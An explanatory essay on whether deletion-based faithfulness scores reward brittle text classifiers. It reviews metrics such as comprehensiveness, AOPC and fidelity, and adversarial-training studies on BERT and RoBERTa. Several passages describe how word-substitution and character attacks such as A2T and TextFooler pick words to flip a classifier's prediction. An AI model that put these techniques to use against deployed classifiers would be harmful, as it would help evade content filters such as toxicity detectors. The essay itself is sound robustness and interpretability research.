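# Do erasure-based faithfulness metrics reward models for being brittle?

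## How deletion scores work and why a fragile model can score well

A text classifier reads a passage, such as a film review, and returns a label and a probability. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it labelled a particular review "positive". Feature attribution methods, which are widely used to address this problem, give each input feature (a word in a text, a pixel in an image) a score for its importance to one prediction. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature. Others, such as LIME and SHAP, run the model on many altered copies of the input and compute scores from the results. Developers often show the scores as a heatmap over the text or image.

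A heatmap can convince people without showing how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a false account of the prediction. Faithfulness is sometimes a legal requirement too. US lenders that turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that those reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

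People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a heatmap. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use tests that they can run on the model itself. In the most common test, erasure, they delete the features that the explanation ranks highest, run the model again, and measure how far the prediction moves. If the features mattered, it should move a lot. The test assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg record without endorsing. They also ask for graded measures of faithfulness, arguing that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful.

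Erasure began as a way to compare explanations of one model. Researchers have since used it to compare models, particularly to argue that a training method makes a model more interpretable. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) describes how they do this. They apply the same attribution method to two models, compute deletion scores for each, and take the model with the higher average to be more interpretable. Comparing models this way is much harder to justify, because a deletion score depends on the model as well as on the explanation.

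### The scores

Two of the standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English-language datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the features that the explanation ranks as most important. Then:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

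$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the important features are removed, so a higher value counts as more faithful. Sufficiency is the fall when only the important features remain, so a lower value counts as more faithful. Either can be negative, which means the model became more confident after losing part of its input. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, gives the same directions. The sign convention can vary, however, so readers need to check it in each paper. Shanklin and colleagues, for example, rewrite eight existing measures in a common form and flip sufficiency so that higher is better for all of them.

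Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that a model's output is 0.6 if a review contains either "great" or "excellent", plus 0.4 if it contains "moving", and that the review contains all three words. An explanation that picks out "great" has a comprehensiveness of 0, because "excellent" keeps the output at 1 when "great" is deleted, and a sufficiency of 0.4. An explanation that picks out "moving" has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.6. Since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, comprehensiveness favours "moving" and sufficiency favours "great". Both results are correct, because comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the chosen words and sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to support it. The answers can differ when the evidence is redundant.

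Both formulas need a decision about how many features to delete. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the evidence that people marked in the dataset, or repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) and average the results. They took the averaging from work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked small patches of an image by importance, overwrote them with random pixel values one after another, and recorded the classifier's score $f$ at each step. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall:

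$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ patches have been deleted, $L$ is the total number of patches deleted, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A larger AOPC means the score fell sooner, so the explanation counts as more faithful. In the main experiments, $L$ was 100 and the patches covered 15.7 per cent of each image. Later papers delete different amounts and divide by slightly different totals, so AOPC values from separate papers are rarely directly comparable.

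Other scores ignore the probability and wait for the label to change. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reported the fraction of a model's attention weights (the internal weights it places on different words) that had to go before its first change of decision. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, counted the share of input tokens instead, replacing each with the placeholder for an unknown word, and called the result infidelity. Crothers and colleagues subtract that share from one to get the fidelity score:

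$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{C_i}{n_i}$$

For the $i$-th of $K$ texts, $n_i$ is the number of tokens and $C_i$ is the number masked, most important first, by the time the predicted class changes. A higher score counts as more faithful. A text whose label never changes gets the full penalty, however good its explanation. Crothers and colleagues show this with part of a positive review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". The attribution method sensibly picked out "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". Masking those three words cut the probability of "positive" from 99.1 to 71.7 per cent, but masking two more raised it to 94.8 per cent, so the label never changed and the explanation received no credit.

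All of these scores need a reference point, usually a random-order control, which is the same score computed on the same model with features deleted in random order. Because no explanation guides the order, the control measures how sensitive the model is to deletion itself. Samek and colleagues plotted their AOPC curves relative to this baseline. DeYoung and colleagues reported it because their metrics "depend on the underlying model", and their results show how large that dependence can be. On film reviews, random order gave a sufficiency of 0.330. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the LIME ordering gave 0.389. Lower sufficiency means greater faithfulness, so by raw score the LIME ordering for one model was less faithful than a random ordering for another. The control is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*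 (2026) includes a baseline that deletes as many tokens as the explanations select, but chooses them at random.

### Two classifiers with the same explanation

The dependence on the model is easiest to see when the correct explanation is known exactly. For example, two linear classifiers might classify a review made of four words, "superb", "funny", "warm" and "clever". Both give "superb" a weight of 2 and each other word a weight of 1. Both add the weights of the words present and predict "positive" if the sum is above a threshold. They differ only in the threshold, which is 1.5 for classifier A and 3.5 for classifier B.

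In a linear model, each word contributes exactly its weight, so the exact attributions are 2, 1, 1 and 1 for both classifiers, and no explanation could be more faithful. The weights sum to 5 on the full review, and both classifiers predict "positive".

Deleting the words one at a time, most important first, lowers the sum from 5 to 3, then 2, then 1. Classifier A changes its label at the third deletion, when the sum falls below its threshold of 1.5. Classifier B changes its label at the first deletion, since 3 is already below its threshold of 3.5. The fidelity scores are 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 for A and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for B.

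When words are deleted in random order, A's prediction changes after three deletions, or after four if "superb" is the last word left. "Superb" is last one time in four, so the average is 3.25. B's prediction changes after one deletion if "superb" goes first, which also happens one time in four, and after two otherwise, for an average of 1.75. The table also gives the probability-based scores, which use the standard logistic function to convert each classifier's result into a probability and treat "superb" as the single top-ranked word.

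| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Deletions before the label changes, important first | 3 | 1 |
| Fidelity score, important first | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average deletions before the label changes, random order | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Fidelity score, random order | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| AOPC over all four deletions | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.64 |

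B scores better on fidelity, comprehensiveness and AOPC because it starts closer to its threshold, not because its explanation is better. A reader who sees "funny, warm, clever" would still call the review positive, so B should not change its label after losing one word. That makes it brittle in the ordinary sense. B scores worse on sufficiency because it cannot reach "positive" from "superb" alone. A training method that improves comprehensiveness but worsens sufficiency should therefore arouse suspicion.

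B also scores far higher than A on the random-order control, which exposes the problem. Subtracting the control does not fix it. The remaining differences are 0.06 for A and 0.19 for B, so B still appears to have the better explanation. This happens because the best and worst deletion orders set different limits on each classifier's score. Fidelity can range only from 0 to 0.25 for A and from 0.5 to 0.75 for B. The exact attributions reach the top of the range for both classifiers, which is why some researchers rescale scores by those limits.

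The score also depends on which output the evaluator measures. If the evaluator measures the fall in the raw sum, the two classifiers get the same score, because each deletion lowers both sums by the same amount. Their scores differ only when the sum passes through a threshold or a probability curve, as it does in nearly every published deletion score for classifiers.

### Four accounts of a higher score

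If a new training method raises a model's deletion score, the method may have made the model more transparent. At least three other explanations are possible, and each leaves different evidence.

A model that has become more fragile in general changes its predictions more easily whichever tokens are deleted, as B does, so its random-order score should rise along with its important-first score. Zafar and colleagues provide direct evidence of this outside toy examples. They trained four language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on each of four classification tasks, then replaced the trained classification layers on top with random ones. On a task of guessing someone's profession from a short biography, BERT's accuracy fell from 86 to 3 per cent. When tokens were deleted in random order, the trained model's prediction changed after an average of 51 per cent of them were gone, compared with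 25 per cent for the version with random layers. This percentage fell in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and one of the two exceptions came from a model that always predicted the same class.

On the biographies, when tokens were deleted in SHAP's order, most important first, the trained BERT changed its prediction after 15 per cent of tokens and the version with random layers after 9 per cent. These results give fidelity scores of 0.85 and 0.91, so the model that could not do the task scored higher. SHAP may well have described both models accurately, but the higher score does not mean the second model is more transparent. Zafar and colleagues recommend that researchers check fidelity against untrained models before using it as a measure.

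A concentrated model relies on fewer features, so deleting the most important ones removes more of the evidence at once. The important-first score should then rise while the random-order score stays the same. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear models that take four features and output 1.0 when all four are present. The first spreads its weight across the features (0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4), and the second concentrates it (0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2). With exact attributions, the average fall in output over four deletions is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. In random order, the expected fall is 0.625 for both, because every feature is equally likely to be deleted at each step.

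Scores that count deletions until the label changes separate concentration from fragility less clearly. If classifiers A and B each moved all of their weight onto "superb" and kept their thresholds, A's random-order fidelity would rise from 0.19 to 0.38, while B's would fall from 0.56 to 0.38. A small change in the random-order version of such a score is therefore weak evidence either way.

Whether concentration is good depends on the use. A model that decides on two words is easier to summarise than one that weighs fifty, but it may also be easier to fool. Edin and colleagues accept that reliance on few features can be desirable, but they want researchers to keep it out of the faithfulness score and measure it separately, for example by the entropy of the attributions (how evenly the importance is spread). The data can also affect deletion scores. Samek and colleagues found a much smaller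 gap between random order and the attribution methods on photographs of cluttered scenes than on pictures of objects, and they suggest that the evidence in a cluttered scene lies almost everywhere.

The team hopes for a better explanation. The new model may suit the attribution method better, so that the method ranks its features more accurately. If so, the method's deletion order should be closer to the best possible order for that model, which is the one with the highest score. Finding that best order requires searching through many candidates. A and B show why the comparison is useful, because their fidelity scores are far apart even though both explanations already give the best order.

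Without such a comparison, even an encouraging pattern is hard to interpret. Samek and colleagues followed one image classifier through training and found that its AOPC rose along with its accuracy. They took this as a sign that well-trained networks pick up the relevant structures in an image and so produce more meaningful heatmaps. That may be right, but the curve could look the same if the network came to rely on a smaller part of the image as it learned, or became more easily disturbed by patches of random pixels.

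The last possibility is that the rise in score is an artefact of the deletion itself. A sentence with half its words masked is unlike anything in ordinary training data, and the model's response to it may have little to do with how it handles normal text. Crothers and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of whole and masked texts, and found that in short film reviews, masking only two important words moved the representation far outside the region that the training data occupied. If the rise in score comes from such effects, it should change when the evaluator removes features in a different way. The method made a large difference for the review fragment about "beautiful images", where masking the three most important words left a probability of 71.7 per cent for "positive" and cutting them out left 88.0 per cent.

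In genomics, the same problem can arise from the input format. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines tests that replace single letters of a DNA sequence with the neutral letter N. For HyenaDNA, the test measures the response to losing evidence. DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, so each replacement also changes how the model splits the sequence, and the test measures both effects at once. This disturbance does not depend on the order of deletion, so it also hides real differences between attribution methods. A random-order control would detect the disturbance but could not distinguish it from general fragility, since random deletions also produce strange inputs. Separating the two requires either a second removal method or a model trained to handle masked text, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes.

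The same training can make a model rely on fewer parts of the input, make it more fragile, and improve its explanations, all at once. An important-first score alone cannot show how much each change contributed to it.

### What deletion does to the right answer

Even a perfect measurement of sensitivity would not settle how sensitive a model should be. That depends on whether deletion changes the true answer, which varies by task. Crothers and colleagues use the example of a classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia, where about 91 per cent of the comments in their data were harmless. Deleting words from a harmless comment will hardly ever make it toxic, so the classifier should keep predicting "not toxic" to the end, but its fidelity score for doing so is zero. In such cases the deletion test is close to an adversarial attack, which changes an input to alter the prediction while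 the true answer stays the same. Crothers and colleagues propose calling what the score measures "sensitivity to iterative masking", which is a fairer name than interpretability.

On other tasks, the problem is that models respond too little to deletion. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier language models on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, both of which formal causal reasoning needs to settle the question. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model that stays nearly as accurate without the information it needs is probably using some shortcut, so a larger drop would have been a good sign. Yet they also found that removing seemingly incidental words from particular questions could change the models' answers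 dramatically.

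## Adversarial training of BERT and RoBERTa: two studies that disagree

Small changes to a text, such as swapping a word for a synonym, can fool a classifier. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches for changes that alter the model's prediction, and developers then train the model on the altered texts with their original labels. This is meant to make the model give the same answer for the original and altered texts.

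Two studies measured how adversarial training affects the deletion scores of classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of similar design. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, found higher scores after adversarial training and concluded that it can make models more interpretable. Crothers and colleagues ran a larger experiment, found no consistent effect, and argued that such scores are a poor basis for comparing models in any case.

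### Training against word substitutions

Attacks on text are slow, because every word has several possible replacements and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. Yoo and Qi designed a cheaper attack called A2T ("Attacking to Training") so that they could generate fresh adversarial examples during training. It first ranks the words by importance:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

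Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector that represents word $x_i$ inside the model, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $L$ is the model's error on the correct label $y$. The value is large when a slight change to the word's vector would change the error a lot. A2T tries replacements from a list of near-synonyms, starting with the top-ranked word. It rejects any that change the part of speech, or that change the text's meaning too much as measured by a small language model. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, while TextFooler, an established attack of the same kind, took 17,268.

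Yoo and Qi trained each model for one pass through the clean data and three more passes with adversarial examples added. Before each of those three passes, they ran new attacks on a fifth of the training set. On IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, the A2T attack's success rate fell from 42.9 to 12.7 per cent against BERT and from 34.3 to 12.4 per cent against RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 93.97 to 94.49 per cent.

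The protection carried over only partly to other attacks. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 66.0 per cent on IMDB, but only from 91.6 to 90.6 per cent on MR, a set of film-review snippets. On Yelp reviews it rose from 55.9 to 57.9 per cent.

To measure interpretability, Yoo and Qi explained 1,000 test texts from each dataset with LIME, deleted up to ten of the top-ranked words, and computed AOPC. The table gives their results in percentage points. "A2T with a masked model" is a variant of the attack that takes its replacements from a language model trained to fill in missing words. Back-translation makes extra training text by translating sentences into German and back, with no adversarial purpose.

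| Dataset | BERT, ordinary | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T with a masked model | BERT, back-translation | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.78 | 10.74 | 9.12 | 6.02 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| MR | 33.43 | 34.25 | 32.17 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Yelp | 12.78 | 13.18 | 11.14 | 11.10 | −1.09 | −1.01 |

The evidence that A2T improves interpretability comes almost entirely from BERT's rise of about three points on IMDB. Its scores rose by only 0.82 points on MR and 0.40 on Yelp. Back-translation lowered the Yelp score by 1.68 points, so an ordinary change of training data can affect the score more than A2T did. Yoo and Qi trained every model three times with different random seeds, but they did not report the spread of the AOPC scores or a random-order control. Without that control, the IMDB rise could reflect better explanations, reliance on fewer words, or greater fragility.

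Robustness alone does not seem to raise AOPC either. The masked-model variant made BERT harder to attack on all three review datasets, but AOPC fell on MR and Yelp.

RoBERTa's scores are close to zero throughout. Yoo and Qi suggested that the model "might be less interpretable than BERT", but the scores are strange enough that they may have another cause. MR snippets are only about twenty words long, so deleting ten words removes around half the text. RoBERTa classified 87.5 per cent of these snippets correctly, yet deleting the ten words that LIME ranked highest left its average confidence almost unchanged.

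In other experiments, RoBERTa was more sensitive to deletion. Zafar and colleagues tested both models on SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. When they deleted tokens in SHAP's order, RoBERTa's prediction changed after 25 per cent were deleted and BERT's after 22 per cent. In random order, the figures were 67 and 61 per cent. On these figures, RoBERTa is only somewhat less sensitive to deletion than BERT.

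One of Yoo and Qi's BERT models also scored near zero. Back-translation cut its AOPC on MR from 33.43 to 0.39, while its accuracy rose from 85.40 to 85.65 per cent. Either the measurement went wrong for some models, or AOPC depends strongly on a property that has little to do with how well a model does the task. In both cases, the near-zero scores are not evidence about RoBERTa's interpretability.

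A rise in BERT's deletion score is compatible with its gain in robustness, because substituting a synonym preserves evidence that deletion removes. Replacing "dull" with "tedious" should not change the prediction, but deleting "dull" may justifiably change a prediction that relied on it. A model could learn to treat the two words alike, and so resist the substitution, while depending more than before on one of them being present. Resistance to A2T is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to missing words.

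### Eight classifiers with similar accuracy and different scores

Crothers and colleagues took their models and attacks from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark of 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers trained on six datasets. They used the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four of the datasets: SST-2, tweets about climate change, comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and Civil Comments, which come from news sites. The classifiers for the two sets of comments label each comment as toxic or not toxic.

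They ranked the tokens with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and then computed the fidelity score. They used 200 texts for each of the eight classifiers, 1,600 in total. They print fidelity as a percentage, so 30.4 means 0.304.

The first three columns of results below are theirs. F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight. The last column is calculated from the two before it, by dividing the fidelity score by the share of texts whose label changed. Texts whose label never changes add nothing to the score, so the result is the average for the texts whose label did change.

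| Dataset | Model | F1 | Fidelity | Label never changed | Fidelity where it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% | 76 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% | 71 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% | 33 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% | 84 |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% | 86 |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% | 83 |
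| Climate tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% | 72 |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% | 84 |

On the Wikipedia comments the two models are equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. The last two columns show where the gap comes from. RoBERTa changed its label on only 14 per cent of comments, after about 16 per cent of the tokens had been erased. BERT changed its label on 91 per cent, but only after about two thirds of the tokens had been erased.

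Most of BERT's changes must have been mistakes, because about 91 per cent of the comments are harmless. Even if BERT changed its label on every toxic comment in the sample, it must also have changed its label on harmless comments that made up at least 80 per cent of the sample. BERT therefore got its higher score mainly by labelling heavily masked harmless comments as toxic, which RoBERTa seldom did. For this reason, Crothers and colleagues say RoBERTa's low score is arguably a strength.

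The label a model gives to a row of placeholders can produce such a gap by itself, because every deletion order ends with that text. If the model labels the row "toxic", its prediction for every comment it first labelled harmless must change at some point, even when the order is random. If it labels the row "not toxic", those predictions may never change. Normal training doesn't determine which label the model will give, because no ordinary text looks like a row of placeholders. Crothers and colleagues warn that models may also respond differently to masking depending on which class they first predicted.

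### Masking as an adversarial attack

Crothers and colleagues use an example from AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, to show how masking can resemble an adversarial attack. BERT correctly classified a story about preparations for a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. When an attack replaced "vote" with "election", BERT classified the story as business news. Masking "vote" caused the same error. The story also mentions the oil market, which may be why BERT was so close to the wrong answer, but neither change made it a business story.

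Adversarial attacks and faithfulness tests also use similar procedures. Yoo and Qi explain that TextFooler chooses which words to attack by deleting each one and measuring how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. This drop is the comprehensiveness score for a single word. A2T uses gradients instead, as the simplest attribution methods do. An attacker then replaces the chosen words with synonyms, while a faithfulness test replaces them with placeholders. On a task where deletion should not change the answer, a high fidelity score therefore means that an attacker needs to remove only a few words to succeed.

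One objection is that masking visibly damages a sentence, while an attack is supposed to leave it readable. Crothers and colleagues reply that other attacks also reduce the quality of text. Asthana and colleagues provide some support for this. They showed each text in a sample of attacked texts to five crowd workers, and found that the original label still fitted about 81 per cent of the toxic comments, but only 51 per cent of the SST-2 sentences and 48 per cent of the climate tweets. In one SST-2 example, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", so the classifier reasonably changed its answer.

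Crothers and colleagues also computed fidelity on successfully attacked texts, and it was higher than on clean texts in 29 of 32 comparisons. For BERT on SST-2, fidelity rose from 49.1 on clean sentences to 87.9 on sentences altered by TextFooler. A successful attack usually makes the wrong prediction depend on one or two altered words. Integrated gradients ranks those words highly, so the test masks them early and the model returns to its original prediction.

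The explanations are probably good in these cases, since they identify the words that fooled the model. Crothers and colleagues suggest using fidelity to study how attacks work. Still, 87.9 is the highest fidelity score in the experiment, and it comes from sentences the researchers selected because the model had changed its answer under attack.

### How masking changes a model's internal representations

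Crothers and colleagues think that models respond so differently because masked texts are unlike the models' training data. To test this, they averaged the vectors from each model's second-last layer to get one vector per text. They then averaged these over a dataset to find its centre, and measured how far the centre moved as they masked more tokens.

Masking about half of a typical text shifted the centre of the Wikipedia comments' vectors by 0.40 for BERT and 0.15 for RoBERTa, measured by cosine similarity (which is based on the angle between two vectors). The vectors also became more alike, as expected when the same placeholder fills more of each text. Crothers and colleagues suggest that the smaller shift may explain why RoBERTa so rarely changed its label on these comments.

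The other datasets give this explanation little support. On Civil Comments, BERT's centre moved by 0.30, twice as far as RoBERTa's on Wikipedia, but its label never changed for 88 per cent of the comments. On SST-2, the shifts were among the smallest, 0.15 and 0.12, but both models' labels changed for about 65 per cent of the sentences. Masked texts are clearly unusual inputs for the model, but whether the label changes must also depend on the direction of the shift, in particular on whether it crosses the boundary between classes.

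### The 32 retrained models

For the main experiment, Crothers and colleagues adversarially trained one model for each combination of four datasets, two model types and four attacks. Of the attacks, TextFooler and Genetic replace words, while DeepWordBug and HotFlip alter characters. Each training set was half original texts and half attacked ones. According to the first version of the paper, *Faithful to Whom?* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023), they kept the settings with the best F1 score on held-out data.

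The table shows fidelity on clean texts before this training and after training on each attack.

| Dataset | Model | Before | DeepWordBug | HotFlip | TextFooler | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 49.1 | 49.9 | 47.9 | 45.4 | 46.4 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 45.5 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 42.0 |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 67.8 | 65.8 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 72.2 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 68.8 | 72.3 |
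| Wikipedia | BERT | 30.4 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 41.2 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 11.8 | 51.4 | 61.3 | 47.4 | 28.0 |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 10.3 | 80.5 | 32.1 | 47.6 | 41.7 |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 5.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 77.0 | 60.3 |

Crothers and colleagues correctly conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity across datasets, but the results are very consistent within each type of task. Fidelity rose for all 16 models trained on toxic comments, by between 10.8 and 81.9 points. Of the 16 models trained on SST-2 and climate tweets, it rose for seven and fell for nine, never by more than 3.7 points. Each score is based on 200 texts, so sampling error alone could produce changes of that size.

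The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found almost no change on short film reviews. Yoo and Qi measured a change of less than one point of AOPC on MR, and Crothers and colleagues measured a change of at most 3.7 points of fidelity on SST-2. The large effects come from the toxicity datasets, which Yoo and Qi did not use.

### Why fidelity rose on toxic comments

The increases occurred on the two tasks where a change of label is least justified. Crothers and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their numbers support it. A fidelity score cannot be higher than the share of texts whose label changes under masking. RoBERTa scored 86.9 on Civil Comments after training on HotFlip, so at least 86.9 per cent of the comments must have changed label, compared with 6 per cent before. Only about 8 per cent of Civil Comments are toxic, so if the sample had the usual proportions,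 more than three quarters of it was non-toxic comments whose label changed.

The model also changed its answers early. A score of 86.9 means that it did so after losing an average of 13 per cent of the tokens, or about seven words of a typical 51-word comment. A person reading a harmless comment with seven words blacked out would rarely judge it abusive.

One likely cause is how Asthana and colleagues built the benchmark. In the toxicity datasets they attacked only toxic comments, reasoning that people usually want to get abuse past a filter and seldom want harmless text blocked. Every attacked comment in the training data was therefore labelled toxic. If the clean half of the Wikipedia training set kept its natural proportions, the share of toxic examples rose from about 9 per cent to about 55 per cent. Training on this mix could make a model more likely to label any comment toxic. Harmless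 comments would then lie closer to the decision boundary and change label after fewer deletions, just as a higher threshold made classifier B easier to change than classifier A.

The models may also have learned to associate damaged text with toxicity, since all the altered comments in their training data were toxic. Filling a comment with placeholders also damages its text.

Scores on the attacked comments support both of these explanations. After training on HotFlip, RoBERTa's fidelity on Civil Comments was 86.9 for clean comments but only 1.0 for attacked ones. Its prediction changed from "not toxic" when a few words were removed, but seems to have stayed "toxic" almost however many were removed. Across all 16 toxicity models, those with high fidelity on clean comments tend to have low fidelity on attacked ones, with a correlation of about −0.8. General fragility or a more accurate ranking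 from integrated gradients should raise both scores, whereas a bias towards "toxic" when words are missing would raise fidelity on clean comments and lower it on attacked ones.

It is harder to tell whether the cause is the changed mix of classes or the link between damage and toxicity. Character attacks damage a text more visibly than synonyms do, because they leave misspelled fragments. Training on character attacks raised fidelity on the toxicity datasets by 51 points on average, compared with 36 for word attacks, which supports the link between damage and toxicity. However, BERT's smallest rise on Civil Comments came after training on HotFlip, a character attack.

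Both explanations also fit the lack of change on SST-2 and climate tweets, where Asthana and colleagues attacked texts of every class, so damaged text was not a sign of any one label. Training on wrong labels may also have hidden a real effect, since the crowd workers' ratings suggest that around half of the attacked texts no longer fit their original label.

Crothers and colleagues report neither the accuracy of the 32 retrained models nor their scores in random order, so some of the models may have become worse classifiers. The most direct check would be to retrain the toxicity models on a class-balanced set of comments with no attacks. If fidelity still rose sharply, the mix of classes would be responsible.

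### Variation between training runs

Crothers and colleagues trained one model for each combination, so their table does not show how much fidelity varies between training runs. They cite Zafar and colleagues as having shown that models that differ only in their random starting values can get very different scores, but that experiment shows something narrower.

Zafar and colleagues trained each of their classifiers twice on the same data, with different starting values in the layers on top of the language model. The two versions agreed on 88 to 98 per cent of predictions. They then measured the overlap between the top quarter of tokens in each version's explanations, dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. The overlap averaged 65 per cent for SHAP and 56 per cent for integrated gradients. For one sentence that praised "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", both versions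 predicted "positive", but their lists of six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn".

This shows that explanations vary between training runs. We can't tell from this whether deletion scores also vary, because Zafar and colleagues published none for the second versions. Both explanations may be correct, since a film review often contains several words of praise and two networks may rely on different ones.

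Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with a version whose top layers were random. For integrated gradients, the average overlap was 50 per cent, nearly as high as the 56 per cent between two trained models. For SHAP it was 29 per cent. The rankings from integrated gradients may therefore depend more on the underlying language model than on what the classifier learned about its task. If so, some of the differences in fidelity between BERT and RoBERTa in the results of Crothers and colleagues, who used integrated gradients throughout, may reflect how well the method suits each model.

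### Recommendations for comparing models

Crothers and colleagues accept deletion scores for comparing explanations of one model, but they advise against comparing models with any score that assumes all models respond alike to partly masked text. They also ask researchers to consider whether deletion changes the true answer for their task, and whether reliance on a few words is desirable, since it may conflict with robustness or fairness.

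The first version of the paper said that using these scores to compare models' interpretability "is not generally a principled approach". The later version says that doing so carries significant risks. The milder wording fits the evidence better. The experiments show that raw fidelity can mislead badly, especially when one class is much more common than the other, but they do not test whether a comparison with suitable controls would work. Raw scores also are not adjusted for each model's own upper and lower limits.

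As an alternative, Crothers and colleagues considered changing features one at a time and checking whether the effects on the model's confidence match the ranking. They note that some attribution methods produce their rankings in a similar way, so this could amount to checking one explanation against another.

Neither fidelity nor AOPC can show whether an adversarially trained model uses the same evidence before and after an attack. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, illustrate this with a model that correctly labels both the original and altered versions of a positive film review. Its explanation highlights "clever" in the original but "cinema", which doesn't indicate quality, in the altered version. The same model mislabels an altered negative review because of the word "cinema". Chen and Ji argue that ordinary adversarial training doesn't prevent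 this because it rewards only correct predictions. Their method learns an importance score for every word in the vocabulary and adds a penalty during training when a word and its substitute have different scores.

The evidence from other fields is mixed too. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often gives image classifiers features that people find easier to interpret, but on other kinds of data it can make explanations less faithful. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) combines robustness training with training guided by the explanations themselves.

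## Training for robustness and for explanations together: REGEX

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, by Li, He and colleagues, introduces REGEX, a method designed to improve explanations directly, whereas Yoo and Qi hoped they would improve as a side effect of adversarial training. REGEX makes a BERT classifier more robust to small changes in its input and also trains its attention to agree with a feature attribution method. Comprehensiveness rose sharply, in one case to nearly four times its former value. The paper also reports a random-order control, which Yoo and Qi did not, so readers can check whether the models had simply become more fragile.

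### How REGEX trains a classifier

REGEX adds three penalties to the ordinary training loss. Two of them are meant to make the model robust. Virtual adversarial training searches for the tiny change to a text's word vectors that moves the model's output furthest, and penalises the model for that movement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{at} = \max_{\delta}\; l\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the word vectors of the whole text, $\delta$ is the change to them, $f$ is the model's output and $l$ is the distance between two outputs. The search needs no correct label because it compares the model's output with its output on the unaltered text. A2T swaps in real words, whereas $\delta$ usually moves the vectors to points that match no word.

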